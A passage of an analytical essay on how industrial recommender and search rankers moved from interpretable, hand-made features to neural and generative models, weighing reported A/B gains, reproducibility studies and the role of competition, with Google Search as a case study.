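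Meta's model, HSTU, takes in almost nothing except the sequence. Zhai and colleagues start from the list of items that a user engaged with, in order of time. They insert slower-changing facts, such as which creators the user follows, only at the points where those facts change. They leave out the counters and ratios altogether, on the grounds that a large enough model can work them out from the actions. Ranking then means predicting the next action in the sequence:

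P(action | video₁, action₁, video₂, action₂, …, candidate)

A small network at the end splits this into separate predictions for different actions, so a company can still combine them with a value formula.

This made the input easier to understand in one respect, because "watched this video, then liked it" is plainer than a weighted counter that decays over time. But engineers lost feature values they could adjust. With a DLRM, engineers could look up that a user had clicked on 12% of the football videos they saw, change the figure to 2%, and rerun the model. HSTU has no such figure, so to test whether football mattered, an engineer has to remove football videos from the history. This also changes the history's length and the order and timing of what is left. The model uses all of these, so the new score reflects more than the loss of football. Partial dependence plots have the same problem,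 because they need a named feature to overwrite.

The relevance weights became harder to interpret too. The Deep Interest Network has one weight for each past item. HSTU stacks similar layers, up to 24 in the largest version that Meta tested, and each layer mixes information from earlier positions in the sequence into later ones. In the upper layers, the position that began as a football match also holds information about what the user did before it, so a high weight there does not show that the match itself was important.

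An auditor checking whether a DLRM used people's age or location could start with its list of features. The list for a model like HSTU is very short and not much help, because it consists of everything the user has done and a few facts about the user.

Hand-made features remained useful. Zhai and colleagues found that a DLRM performed worse without its hand-made features, and that DLRMs could still beat the new design when there was little computing power. *Catalog-Native LLM* (2025) describes a later model, MTGR, as adding hand-made features to a generative design, and *Beyond the Flat Sequence* (2026) reports that MTGR adapted HSTU to make better use of cross features.

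### One model instead of a pipeline

HSTU changed the models used for retrieval and ranking but kept the two tasks separate. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with hundreds of millions of daily users, merged them into a single model that generates recommendations directly. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced the model in *OneRec*, and *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes it more fully. Kuaishou's old pipeline applied hundreds of goals at different stages, and these sometimes conflicted. It also used over half of its serving resources for communication and storage rather than for the models' calculations.

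OneRec generates recommendations much as a language model generates a sentence, so it needs a vocabulary for videos. Kuaishou first computes an embedding for each video from its caption, tags, speech, on-screen text, cover and five frames, and trains these embeddings so that videos with similar audiences are close together. It then sorts the videos into 8,192 groups and records each video's group number. It subtracts the group's centre from the video's embedding, sorts the remainders into another 8,192 groups, and repeats the subtraction and sorting once more. The three group numbers form the video's code, from coarse to fine. About 550 billion codes are possible, far more than there are videos, so the model sometimes generates a code that belongs to no video. Kuaishou gives it an extra reward in training for generating valid codes.

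To recommend a video, the model takes in the user's history and generates the three numbers in turn:

P(video) = P(first) × P(second | first) × P(third | first and second)

In production it generates 512 candidates this way.

This makes it easier to find out why a video never appeared, because no earlier stage could have dropped it. An engineer can compute the probability of any video's code and see which of its three numbers made it unlikely. But the numbers have no labels, so while the engineer can list the videos that share a first number and guess their theme, the guess may be wrong.

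The oldest part of a user's history also loses detail before it reaches the model. OneRec can draw on up to 100,000 past videos by grouping similar ones and replacing each with the most typical video in its group, so a cooking video from years ago may be represented by a different cooking video. The model still uses features chosen by people, including age, gender, tags and viewing times, and Kuaishou's tests showed that the fuller set of features improved its recommendations.

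Kuaishou's engineers also replaced the value formula, whose weights they found hard to tune by hand, with a neural network that outputs a single "P-Score" for each user and video. During training, OneRec generates a batch of videos for a user, the network scores them, and OneRec becomes more likely to produce those that scored above the batch's average.

The company still sets a weight for each action, but the weight now applies to errors in training the P-Score network. For a given user and video, the score that minimises the weighted error is:

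P-Score = (w(like) × P(like) + w(comment) × P(comment) + …) / (w(like) + w(comment) + …)

If the weights are the same for everyone, a perfectly trained network would output a weighted average of the probabilities, which is again a value formula. A real network only approximates that average. It learns to predict each action separately as a side task, so engineers can see those predictions, but they cannot add them up to get the exact score. An outsider who obtained the weights could no longer use them to calculate a post's exact score.

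Business goals also move into training. In a staged system, a boost for new creators might be a rule that an engineer can find and switch off. In OneRec, it can be a reward, and after training its effect is spread across the model's parameters. To remove that effect, engineers have to train the model further without the reward. Kuaishou presents this change as an advantage, since patching rules at every stage had left the old system bloated and hard to improve.

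*Catalog-Native LLM* is more hopeful about generative recommenders, and argues that they could improve transparency because they are well suited to generating explanations. OneRec itself generates three numbers rather than an explanation. Any explanations from a generative recommender would be post-hoc, and would need the same checks for faithfulness as any others.

### What runs now

Systems like OneRec are spreading, mostly in China, judging by published work. According to *MiniOneRec* (2025), generative recommenders had "started to replace heavy cascade systems" at industrial scale by October 2025. Kuaishou has since extended the approach to its online shop with *OneMall* (2026), and the works cited in *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) include generative systems for live streaming and large-scale advertising. *Generative End-to-end Ad Retrieval at Douyin* (2026) applies the idea to finding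 adverts on Douyin, another Chinese short-video app.

Papers like these describe what a company has built, but often not how much of its traffic the new model handles. The OneRec report is an exception. In June 2025 the model handled about a quarter of requests in Kuaishou's main apps, while the older pipeline still handled most of them.

Older designs are still common elsewhere. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) describes DLRMs as widely adopted in industry and notes that they can grow to petabytes, most of it embedding tables. X has a Grok-based ranker but still gathers candidates before ranking them. An auditor in 2026 could therefore find a DLRM with hand-made counters at one company, a sequence model inside a staged pipeline at another, and a single model with no stages to inspect at a third.

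## How large the gains were

Most published tests compare a new neural network with an older system that was already unreadable, so it is hard to tell how much a company gives up by keeping a ranker its engineers can read. Of the seven live tests below, only the first two used logistic regression as the baseline.

| Source | System | Baseline | Test | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Wide & Deep, Google Play | Tuned logistic regression | 3 weeks, 1% of users per group | Installs +3.9% |
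| Guo and colleagues | DeepFM, Huawei's app market | Tuned logistic regression | 7 days, one section of the shop | Click rate up more than 10% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Deep Interest Network, Alibaba | Earlier neural ranker | Almost a month | Click rate up to +10.0%, revenue per thousand views +3.8% |
| *Deep Interest Evolution Network for Click-Through Rate Prediction* | Its successor, Alibaba | Neural base model | 5 weeks | Click rate +20.7%, revenue per thousand views +17.1% |
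| Zhai and colleagues | HSTU ranker, Meta | DLRM | Live A/B test | Main engagement event +12.4%, main consumption event +4.4% |
| Deng and colleagues | OneRec, Kuaishou | Staged pipeline | 1% of traffic | Watch time +1.68% |
| *OneRec Technical Report* | OneRec, two Kuaishou apps | Staged pipeline | 1 week, 5% of traffic | Time in app +0.54% and +1.24% |

The percentages aren't comparable because some measure installs, some clicks and some minutes of viewing. Companies also have little reason to publish tests in which the new network did worse, so the table probably makes networks look better than they are on average.

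### Against a model engineers could read

The Google Play test is the cleanest comparison because the control and treatment groups got rankers trained on the same features, and the control was a highly optimised logistic regression with many hand-made feature crosses. A third group got only the neural part of the new ranker, which raised installs by 2.9% over the control. Combining the neural and linear parts raised installs by about one more percentage point.

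Although the network alone beat the logistic regression in the live test, it did slightly worse offline. AUC, a common offline measure, is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen item the user acted on above one the user ignored, so random guessing gets 0.5. The logistic regression scored 0.726, the network alone 0.722, and the combination 0.728. An engineer choosing between the first two on AUC would have kept the more readable model and missed the 2.9% gain. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the live system gained by showing people new apps and learning from their responses.

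In 2016, YouTube's engineers published offline test results for their ranker. They took pairs of videos from the same page, one clicked and one not. If the ranker scored the unclicked video higher, they counted the clicked video's watch time as mispredicted. Random guessing would mispredict about half of the watch time. A linear model, with no hidden layers, mispredicted 41.6%. Adding one layer of 256 units cut this to 36.9%, and using three layers of 1,024, 512 and 256 units cut it to 34.6%, so about two thirds of the improvement could be achieved with one small layer.

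That linear model was the network without its hidden layers, not a logistic regression that a team had spent years tuning. The engineers did say that the network predicted watch time better than YouTube's previous linear and tree-based methods, but they gave no figure.

Hand-written combinations of features, called crosses, may explain much of the difference between the published comparisons. On Alibaba's advert records, Zhou and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.574 for logistic regression and 0.597 for a plain neural ranker, a gap 23 times the 0.001 gain they consider worth deploying a new model for. But Alibaba's features included no crosses, and they call their regression a weak baseline. At Google Play, where engineers had supplied crosses, the regression's AUC was only 0.002 below the combined model's. The two companies' data are too different for a strict comparison, but part of a network's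 benefit seems to be that it supplies combinations people would otherwise have to write by hand.

### Against the previous network

The other tests in the table show how much a company would lose by keeping its current system. That amount depends heavily on what the company measures.

At Alibaba, the Deep Interest Network raised clicks by up to 10.0% but revenue by only 3.8%. If both figures describe the same traffic, each click brought in nearly 6% less. One likely reason is the ranking rule, which multiplies an advertiser's bid by the predicted click rate raised to a power greater than 1. Suppose advert A has a 2% click rate and a bid of 1 yuan per click, while advert B has a 1% click rate and a bid of 2.50 yuan. B would earn 0.025 yuan per view and A only 0.020. But with a power of 1.5, A scores 0.0028 and B scores 0.0025, so the system shows A, which gets more clicks but earns less. In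 the later Alibaba test, the price per click fell by only 3.0%, and most of the gain in clicks carried over to revenue.

Meta's gains were also smaller in how often people came back than in what they did in the feed. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) reports 30-day tests of a successor to HSTU on a video service with billions of daily users. The successor raised a consumption measure by 4.11% and engagement measures by 2.27% to 8.2% compared with HSTU. Two top-line measures, a category that includes visits and daily active users, rose by 0.217% and 0.037%. Meta's engineers call this one of the largest impacts in several years, and consider rises of 0.05% and 0.01% in those two measures highly significant.

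Gains at Kuaishou were similarly small. According to *CREAD* (2024), a new production algorithm there typically raises watch time by 0.1% to 0.2%. *KuaiFormer* (2024) reports that a neural model for finding candidate videos raised watch time by 0.126% to 0.411% in three parts of the service, making it one of the company's most significant retrieval experiments that year.

OneRec's gains were larger, but they appeared only when Kuaishou added a reward model that scored the generated videos and picked the best, which is much the same job that a ranker did in the old pipeline. Time in the app then rose by 0.54% on Kuaishou and 1.24% on Kuaishou Lite. Merging the pipeline into a single generative model had raised it by only 0.01% and 0.06%, below the 0.1% that the company counts as significant.

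The largest recent gain comes from 1688, Alibaba's wholesale site. *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports a 15-day test on a homepage module, with users randomly assigned to one of three systems. The new generative recommender increased the value of goods sold by 25.3% over a traditional, non-generative one (95% confidence interval 21.6% to 29.0%) and by 3.4% over the existing generative one (0.8% to 6.1%). Because the test compared whole systems, it doesn't show how much of the 25.3% gain came from the generative design and how much from other differences.

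Executives quote bigger numbers than most engineers do. On its earnings call for the third quarter of 2025, Meta (2025) said that its recommenders had "led to 5% more time spent on Facebook" and 10% more on Threads. It did not give a baseline, and the figures may combine the effects of many launches. Meta also said that people were spending over 30% more time on Instagram videos than a year earlier. This is even weaker evidence of better recommendations, because changes in the number of users, the supply of videos and the design of the app can also affect viewing time.

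### What one per cent is worth

Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026. One per cent of that is $646 million, or about $2.6 billion over a year at the same rate. If costs had stayed the same, an extra $646 million would have raised the quarter's operating income of $13.0 billion by 5%.

A 1% rise in clicks or viewing would usually raise revenue by less than 1%. Alibaba's two tests imply that revenue rose by about 0.4% and 0.8% for each 1% rise in clicks. If the same ratios held at Meta, which is only a guess, 1% more clicks on adverts would add roughly $250 million to $530 million to its quarterly revenue.

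Much smaller gains still matter at Meta's scale. Its engineers call a 0.05% change in visits or daily users highly significant. If revenue rose by the same percentage, the company would take in another $32 million a quarter, which would probably pay for a few hundred engineers to debug a ranker they can't interpret. A company that compares only the added revenue with the engineers' pay will choose the neural network, unless the model causes a failure that costs more.

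The cost of computing has to be subtracted from the gain, and it can be large. Zhai and colleagues trained an HSTU model using nearly as much computation per year as was used in total to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. One version needed 285 times as much computation as the production DLRM, but because it shared work between candidates when serving recommendations, it could score them at least 1.5 times as fast.

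### Do networks win on equal data?

Academic researchers can't run A/B tests on YouTube, so they compare models on public datasets. Several careful studies of this kind have found that the reported gains from neural recommenders came from comparing them with weak baselines.

*Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) examined 18 neural recommenders from leading conferences. The researchers could reproduce the results of only seven with reasonable effort. When they properly tuned simple methods, including the kind of item-to-item comparison that Amazon had used, those methods often beat six of the seven. The seventh clearly beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. People who propose a new model tend to spend weeks tuning it and much less time tuning the models they compare it with, which is enough to make the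 new model look better when it isn't.

Neural collaborative filtering is a popular design that replaces matrix factorisation's multiplication of embeddings with a small network, which can in theory learn the multiplication and much else. In *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited* (2020), Rendle, Krichene and colleagues tuned plain matrix factorisation and found that it did much better than the neural design on the two datasets used to promote that design. They also found that a network needs a lot of data and many units to learn even the multiplication. Matrix factorisation is the simpler model, but it isn't really readable either, since its factors have no names.

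Boosted trees also held up against neural rankers. In *Are Neural Rankers Still Outperformed by Gradient Boosted Decision Trees?*, Qin, Yan and colleagues (2021) tested models on three public web-search datasets. A strong implementation of LambdaMART, a boosted-tree method, beat most published neural rankers by a wide margin. Some earlier papers had compared their networks with a weaker implementation of LambdaMART. The team then built a network that roughly matched the strong one, partly by rescaling the numerical inputs and adding random noise during training. The datasets suited trees because people had already turned each search and page into a list of numerical features.

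These problems have continued. Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025) tested five neural models that try to infer what a user currently intends to do, and at least one traditional model consistently beat each of them. For two of the five, the published code and settings did not reproduce the published results. *Diffusion Recommender Models and the Illusion of Progress* (Benigni, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach, 2025) reports similar results for four recommenders based on diffusion, a technique best known for generating images.

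Industry engineers can reply that public datasets have too little data and too few features to show what networks do well. A record in MovieLens, a public dataset of film ratings, contains little beyond a user, a film, a rating and a time. Some evidence supports this reply. *UNGER* (2025) reports that HSTU stopped improving at eight layers on a dataset of Amazon beauty products and got worse with more. On Meta's own data, Zhai and colleagues found that performance kept rising with computation, up to a model with 24 layers.

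Dataset size can't be the whole explanation, though. Zhou and colleagues compared logistic regression with their plain neural ranker on three datasets, measuring how far each model's AUC rose above 0.5. The regression fell short by 1.6% on MovieLens, which had 20 million examples. It fell short by 24% on both Amazon's electronics reviews, with 1.7 million examples, and Alibaba's data, with 2.1 billion. The contents of the records therefore seem to have mattered more than their number.

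*Deep Learning for Recommender Systems: A Netflix Case Study* (Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues, 2021) reports that deep networks at first brought no significant improvement over well-tuned older methods. They outperformed those methods only after engineers added many features of different types. Airbnb's first neural ranker likewise only matched its boosted trees. Covington and colleagues found that, without hidden layers, YouTube's network for choosing candidates performed much like the matrix factorisation it replaced. Adding the layers helped it use inputs beyond the list of watched videos.

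Zhai and colleagues tested the effect of a model's inputs separately from the effect of its design, at least for two kinds of network. They divided each model's prediction error by the error from always predicting the average rate, so a lower score is better. They count a drop of 0.001 as significant.

| Model and inputs | Engagement error | Consumption error |
|---|---|---|
| DLRM with all its features | 0.4982 | 0.7842 |
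| DLRM with only HSTU's features | 0.5053 | 0.7925 |
| HSTU with only the items users engaged with | 0.4851 | 0.7903 |
| HSTU with its full inputs | 0.4845 | 0.7645 |

HSTU outperformed the DLRM on both tasks when the two had the same features, so its design helped. But when HSTU was given only the items that users had engaged with, it predicted consumption worse than the full DLRM. It outperformed the full DLRM on both tasks only with the richer history.

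There is strong evidence that networks outperform readable rankers by using more data, but weaker evidence that they do better on the same data. That weaker evidence comes mainly from the Google Play test and a few offline comparisons, and the reproducibility studies show how easily such comparisons go wrong. Going back to a readable ranker is therefore harder than the academic results suggest, because a company would also have to give up some of the inputs or pay people to turn them into named features again.

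### Must an accurate ranker be unreadable?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that people too readily accept the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. When data come as meaningful features and are carefully prepared, she says, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. One of the paper's examples is a short list of rules that uses age, sex and the number of past offences to predict rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use.

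Rudin also argues that such models are generally likely to exist, because finite data usually allow many different models that predict almost equally well. If the set of these models is large, it probably contains at least one that a person can understand. Finding it may take more work, but an interpretable model makes errors in the data easier to see, and correcting them can improve accuracy.

There is a recommender that supports Rudin's case. Steck's *Embarrassingly Shallow Autoencoders for Sparse Data* (2019) describes a linear model that learns one weight from every item to every other item:

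score for item i = sum of B(j, i), over every item j in the user's history

The model beat deep networks on most of the public datasets in the paper. As with Amazon's method, an engineer can list exactly what each past item added to a score, although the weights are not simple counts, because training adjusts each one for all the other items. The model is hard to scale because the number of weights grows with the square of the number of items. A shop with 100,000 products would need 10 billion weights, which is feasible. Instagram chooses from billions of posts, and a full table for one billion of them would have a billion billion entries.

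Two of Rudin's premises also fit large recommenders badly. The first is that the data consist of meaningful features. Someone has to construct such features from a list of watched videos, and the networks gained most from inputs like this. The second depends on what counts as performing "almost equally well." In a study of rearrest, a difference of 0.002 in AUC would be too small to distinguish from noise. Google Play's regression was that close to the combined model, but the combined model still brought 3.9% more installs. With hundreds of millions of users, a company can detect and profit from very small differences, so far fewer models count as equally good.

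I accept Rudin's claim that accuracy does not have to mean giving up interpretability, but I still expect some trade-off in a large feed. Its size is uncertain because companies rarely test an interpretable model that has had as much money and as many years of work as the network. Rudin's title also limits the argument to high-stakes decisions. Whether ranking a feed counts as a high-stakes decision depends partly on how its gains affect users.

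### Whether users gain

A company that calls a rise in watch time a benefit is assuming that people watch more because they like what they see. Covington and colleagues acknowledge that YouTube rarely learns whether users were satisfied, and trains its recommender on noisy signals from their behaviour instead.

Other measures do not always support the assumption. In *CREAD*'s five-day test on Kwai, Kuaishou's overseas app, watch time rose by 0.291%, while likes, follows, shares and comments did not change significantly. People may have enjoyed the extra videos without bothering to press anything, or they may just have taken longer to stop, and the test cannot distinguish between these.

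The individual changes are small. *SWIM* (2026) describes a new model for choosing between whole lists of videos on Kuaishou, where over 400 million daily users spend more than two hours each. In a week-long test, the model raised time in the app by 0.351%, or about 25 seconds per person per day. Across all users, that would be about 2.8 million hours a day. Whether the extra time is good for someone depends on what they would otherwise have done with it, which Kuaishou does not observe.

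Retention is somewhat better evidence, because someone who regrets an evening of scrolling may not open the app the next day. In the same test, retention rose by 0.048% (interval 0.01% to 0.09%). *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) reports that 0.19% more users of Kwai in Brazil were still active after seven days. These gains are evidence in favour of the rankers, but people also return out of habit, and a week is too short for many regrets to show.

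A gain for viewers can be a loss for the people who make the videos. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) found that likes, follows and comments rose on Kuaishou's two apps while views of new videos fell by 44.7% on one and 36.7% on the other. The Brazilian version of OneRec later added a component for new videos and raised its measure for them by 2.09% over an earlier OneRec, so engineers can improve results for new videos if they decide to measure them.

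In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with 48 US states over the alleged effects of social media on teenagers' mental health (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). At Meta's current revenue, a 1% gain in revenue would take about seven years to bring in that amount. The settlement doesn't show that neural rankers were to blame, since the states' complaint was about social media in general.

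## How far competition caused the change

Even a company with no rivals has reason to launch the ranker that earns more, so the gains from neural rankers don't show that competition caused the switch. Competition caused it only if companies gave up readable models sooner, or more completely, than they would have without rivals.

### The launch rule

The argument that competition made recommender systems harder to interpret starts with how a single company chooses its rankers. Engineers build a new ranker and run an A/B test against the current one. If engagement or revenue rises by enough, the company launches the new ranker and tests later candidates against it. The test lasts a few weeks and doesn't measure how long an engineer will need to trace a fault a year later, so a loss of interpretability doesn't count against a candidate. Interpretability can therefore decline over successive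 launches without anyone deciding to give it up.

Suppose each launch adds 0.1% to viewing time and makes a typical fault take 3% longer to trace. Hardly anyone would notice the 3%. After 40 such launches, viewing time is up 4.1%, and a fault that used to take two days to trace takes six and a half. Managers might hesitate if they compared the first model with the fortieth, but the launch rule doesn't require them to.

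Competition makes it more expensive for a company to return to a readable ranker. Suppose returning would reduce viewing time per user by 2%, and revenue would fall in proportion. A company without rivals would lose 2% of its revenue. If 5% of users also left for a rival's better feed, the company would lose 6.9% (1 − 0.98 × 0.95). The rival would face the same loss if it switched, so neither can easily return alone. In this example competition more than triples the loss, but many companies would refuse to give up even 2%.

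Companies' disclosures about launches fit the first part of the argument. Kuaishou judges a new model by time spent in the app, and Alibaba's engineers judge one by AUC. Facebook weakened its "bad for the world" model because people opened the app less often. These cases show which metrics companies use when deciding to launch a model or hold it back, but they don't rule out that interpretability sometimes matters too.

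Google considered complexity, which is related to interpretability, when deciding what to launch in Search. Pandu Nayak, who led search quality at Google, testified in the US government's antitrust case against the company in October 2023 that launch decisions took into account human ratings, live tests, computing capacity, delay and complexity (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial*, 2023). He didn't say how much weight complexity got, and a complex system can still be interpretable, but a strict version of the launch rule would leave complexity out altogether.

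Considering a property at launch may not be enough to protect it, though. Nayak described how Google used to handle latency, the time a user waits for results. A "latency tzar" assessed how much delay each launch would add but couldn't stop the launch, because Google put the quality of results first. Latency gradually rose, and Google later gave teams latency budgets, which seemed to work better. Interpretability is harder to budget because, unlike latency, it has no agreed unit. A company that wanted to set such a budget would first have to choose a measure, perhaps the hours engineers need to trace a sample of faults.

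### What rivals changed

Google did react when a rival became faster. In June 2017, its engineers found that results from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, arrived about 300 milliseconds sooner on mobile browsers. An internal email that month set a goal of cutting Google's average latency by 300 milliseconds. Nayak preferred to describe this as Google reducing its own latency rather than trying to match Bing, but he agreed that the two numbers were the same.

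Google could measure how quickly Bing returned results, but no company can measure how quickly a rival's engineers trace a fault, and users can't choose a search engine on that basis. Competition therefore pushes companies to match each other on speed and quality, and rewards a readable ranking system only if readability eventually improves one of those.

TikTok put a different kind of pressure on Google. Nayak testified that his team had recently compared Google with TikTok because young people were increasingly looking for information there (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2023). Google could rate its own results and Bing's on a common scale, but TikTok looked too different, so these comparisons were mostly qualitative. Prabhakar Raghavan, another senior Google executive, testified that the company's leaders feared becoming irrelevant to younger users (Barakat, 2023).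 Both men were witnesses for Google, which had an interest in looking vulnerable because it was accused of monopoly. Even if the fear was real, neither man connected it in his testimony to a change in any ranker.

Competition from TikTok also can't have prompted the neural rankers that engineers at YouTube and Google Play published in 2016, because TikTok didn't launch outside China until 2017. It could have sped up later changes, such as Meta's move from hand-made features to raw sequences of actions. But Zhai and colleagues argued for that design by comparing it with Meta's own previous ranker, a comparison that a company without rivals would also make.

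### Cheaper to build, easier to copy

Some other likely causes had little to do with rivals. Neural rankers could reduce the work of inventing and maintaining features, although the early ones still needed a great deal of it. Danny Sullivan, a journalist who had covered search for nearly 20 years, suggested in MarTech's *What's Next, As Google's Head Of Search Leaves* that machine learning might cost Google less than constantly updating hand-written code. A readable system can also become hard to manage as engineers add to it. HuffPost's *Do Search Engine Algorithms Get More Complicated Over Time?* offers a rule of thumb that a simple hand-written rule is easier to maintain than a learned system, but a well-designed learned system is less complex than a complicated hand-written one. On that view, some companies had already lost much of the benefit of readable rankers before they replaced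 them.

Hardware limited what companies could run. Nayak said Google's investment in its own machine-learning chips made it possible to develop BERT, the language model behind one of its ranking systems. RankBrain, Google's first neural ranking system, rescored only the top 20 or 30 results because running it on hundreds or thousands took too much computation. So Google still used its readable signals for some of the ranking, because they took less computation.

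Shared software made the designs easier to copy. After Facebook published the code for DLRM in 2019, other companies could start from a working design.

The influence of research fashion is harder to establish. The reproducibility studies found that academics had often overstated the gains from neural recommenders, which could have led companies to expect too much. An A/B test should reveal when a model doesn't improve results, but it doesn't determine which projects get engineers. Netflix and Airbnb both kept working on neural networks that at first did no better than their older models. The launch rule can't explain why they persisted. The engineers must have expected the networks to do better later, and published research probably contributed to that expectation.

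Kuaishou competes with Douyin, but its engineers also replaced their pipeline because it had conflicting goals and wasted hardware, problems they would have wanted to fix even without a rival. Competition probably made the change faster and harder to reverse across the industry, but there is much less reason to think the change required it.

### Google Search before and after RankBrain

Google Search is a useful test of competition's role because it was dominant and kept a largely interpretable ranker for longer than YouTube or Google Play. Like a recommender system, a search engine scores candidates and ranks them, though it answers a query rather than filling a feed. Nayak testified that in his first decade at Google, from 2004 to 2014, the team used little machine learning and built its ranking functions by hand. He said that the systems reliably went wrong and that engineers wanted to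 be able to find out why.

By 2008, Google was running a learned ranking model in parallel with its hand-made one and getting very similar results, according to KDnuggets' *New Poll* (2008). Greg Linden's blog post *Machines versus humans at Google* (2008) reports two reasons that Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, gave for not switching. The engineers believed they could do better than a learned model, and they worried that it would fail catastrophically on searches unlike its training data. Google gave up little performance by keeping the model it understood, so its choice doesn't show whether it would have kept a readable ranker that performed worse.

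Google launched RankBrain in 2015, while Amit Singhal was in charge of search. Nayak called it the biggest single improvement to search that he could remember. Google described it as its third most important ranking signal, although Sullivan complained that the company had given only two or three examples of what it did. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *After losing a pioneering leader, where is Google's AI search going?*, Singhal approved RankBrain but hesitated to use machine learning more widely because it was unpredictable and hard to see into. The newspaper didn't quote Singhal on this, so the account is second-hand. If it is right, the gain was large enough to overcome the doubts of the person best placed to refuse RankBrain.

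It is less clear whether a rival forced the decision. MediaPost attributed the change to rising competition. Nayak testified that Google had heard that Microsoft used a lot of machine learning, but he denied that Google improved its search only when it sensed competition. He had reason to deny it, because the government was arguing that Google could get away with being "good enough". Still, his figures make it hard to see RankBrain as an attempt to catch up with Bing. Google's main measure of quality is a score from 0 to 100, based on judgements by about 16,000 human raters. Google had led Bing by roughly three to four points over the years, while removing all of Wikipedia from Google's index would lower its score by about half a point.

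In February 2016 Singhal announced his retirement, and Google replaced him with John Giannandrea, its head of machine learning and artificial intelligence. Mega.mu's *AI Is Transforming Google Search. The Rest of the Web Is Next* (2016), a repost from WIRED, treated the two men as a metaphor for a company-wide shift towards neural networks. But RankBrain predated the handover, and the search team remained cautious afterwards. In 2017 Gary Illyes of Google said that machine learning wouldn't take over most of the ranking because it was too hard to debug, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2017). According to an internal presentation from 2019, Google was not turning ranking over entirely to deep learning because it was "still a black box".

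### One unreadable row in a readable sum

Google compromised by keeping a ranking function that engineers understood and feeding the neural networks' outputs into it as additional signals. The U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), a set of interview notes, describes a debugging screen that shows each search result's total score and its score on each top-level signal. Engineers can compare any two results to see which signals differ.

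The top-level signals combine more than 100 raw signals, and the notes describe the combination as a weighted sum of logarithms:

top-level signal = w₁ log r₁ + w₂ log r₂ + …

Each r is a raw signal, such as a count of links to the page. If links had a weight of 0.5, for example, doubling them would add 0.5 × log 2, or about 0.35 using natural logarithms, whatever the page's other signals. Google also designs each signal so that raising it always moves a page in the same direction. An ordinary neural network doesn't guarantee either property.

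The screen can show that DeepRank, the system based on BERT, lifted one page above another, but not why. Google's engineers could partly remedy this by breaking DeepRank's output into components that resembled the traditional signals. According to the notes, combining these components with the traditional signals produced better results. If so, the same change improved Google's ranking and made it easier to interpret, but the notes contain no figures for either improvement.

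### Kim's account of the advantage over Bing

The fullest defence of readable signals comes from Hyung-Jin Kim, a Google engineer who had worked on ranking for many years. The U.S. Department of Justice's notes of an interview with Kim, *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), became exhibit PXR0356 in the antitrust case. Kim said that engineers had hand-crafted almost every signal apart from RankBrain and DeepRank, so that if anything broke, Google would know what to fix. Kim thought that Microsoft had built very complex learned systems that were hard to repair, and that deep learning had made the problem worse. Kim called Google's approach a big advantage over Bing and others.

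Engineers used statistics to build most "hand-crafted" signals. They ran a regression on data such as page content, clicks and human ratings, then chose a function, often an S-shaped curve like the σ in Google's advert model, and worked out its thresholds. The numbers came partly from data, but the engineers chose the shape of the curve and could adjust it.

"Almost every signal" is also a count, which gives little indication of how much each signal affects the ranking. RankBrain and DeepRank were the two largest improvements Nayak could recall. Kim's exceptions also do not include RankEmbed, which Nayak listed as the third of Google's main deep-learning ranking models. An engineer could therefore understand the great majority of signals and still be unable to explain why many results rank above others.

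Google's company-wide dominance can't explain why Search held back from neural rankers, because YouTube and Google Play belonged to the same rich company and both had adopted them by 2016. This counts against one reading of the history, that Google could keep its search signals readable because it dominated the market. Its lead in quality was several times larger than the value of Wikipedia, so on that reading it could give up some quality and still be ahead.

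Kim's alternative reading is that readable signals helped Google compete. The faults engineers had to fix offer some support for this. Google once put a Holocaust denier's page at the top of the results for "did the Holocaust occur", and content farms filled the web with cheap articles written to rank well. Anyone could type the same query and see the failure, so Google needed to correct it quickly without disturbing other results. A bad recommendation in a personal feed attracts less attention because few other people see that feed.

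Search also judged success differently. Nayak said that live tests tend to reward clickbait, and that small improvements in page quality often worsened the test results. Google therefore relied mainly on its human raters. A ranker that succeeded by predicting clicks, as many feed rankers do, would have done well on a measure that the search team distrusted. This may explain more of the difference between Search and YouTube than market dominance or a principled preference for readable models.

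None of this establishes that readability put Google ahead of Bing. Nayak also pointed to Google's larger index, which helps especially with rare queries because a search engine can't return a page it hasn't stored. Microsoft's engineers saw their approach as a strength too. Search Engine Roundtable reported that Frédéric Dubut of Bing argued that machine learning generalises well, which helps a search engine order pages as human judges would.

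### What Google stood to gain from this account

Google's lawyers took part in the interview with Kim when the company was resisting demands to share search data with rivals. Kim said competitors could use data on clicks, queries and web addresses to deduce Google's curves and thresholds without repeating the years of work behind them. Google could make a good argument against sharing by pointing to signals that people had painstakingly designed and others could easily copy.

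That is a reason to discount the account, but not to reject all of it. Google's engineers had defended hand-made ranking since at least 2008, and the 2019 presentation was an internal document that predated the lawsuit. The argument against sharing also did not depend on hand-crafting. In the January interview, Nayak said that a rival could train a deep-learning model to imitate Google's results without obtaining the signals. So there is good evidence that Google valued being able to debug its ranker. Kim's claim that this gave Google a big advantage over Bing has much weaker support, because it comes from an engineer with a stake in the matter and nobody has tested it.

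### Google's ranking in 2026

Shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google moved more than 1,000 engineers, about 20% of its search engineering team, to generative AI, according to a former employee cited by Administrata. This is stronger evidence of competitive pressure than anything known about RankBrain, because the move closely followed a rival's product. By January 2025, Nayak said, Google was rethinking its search system from the ground up, with a larger role for language models.

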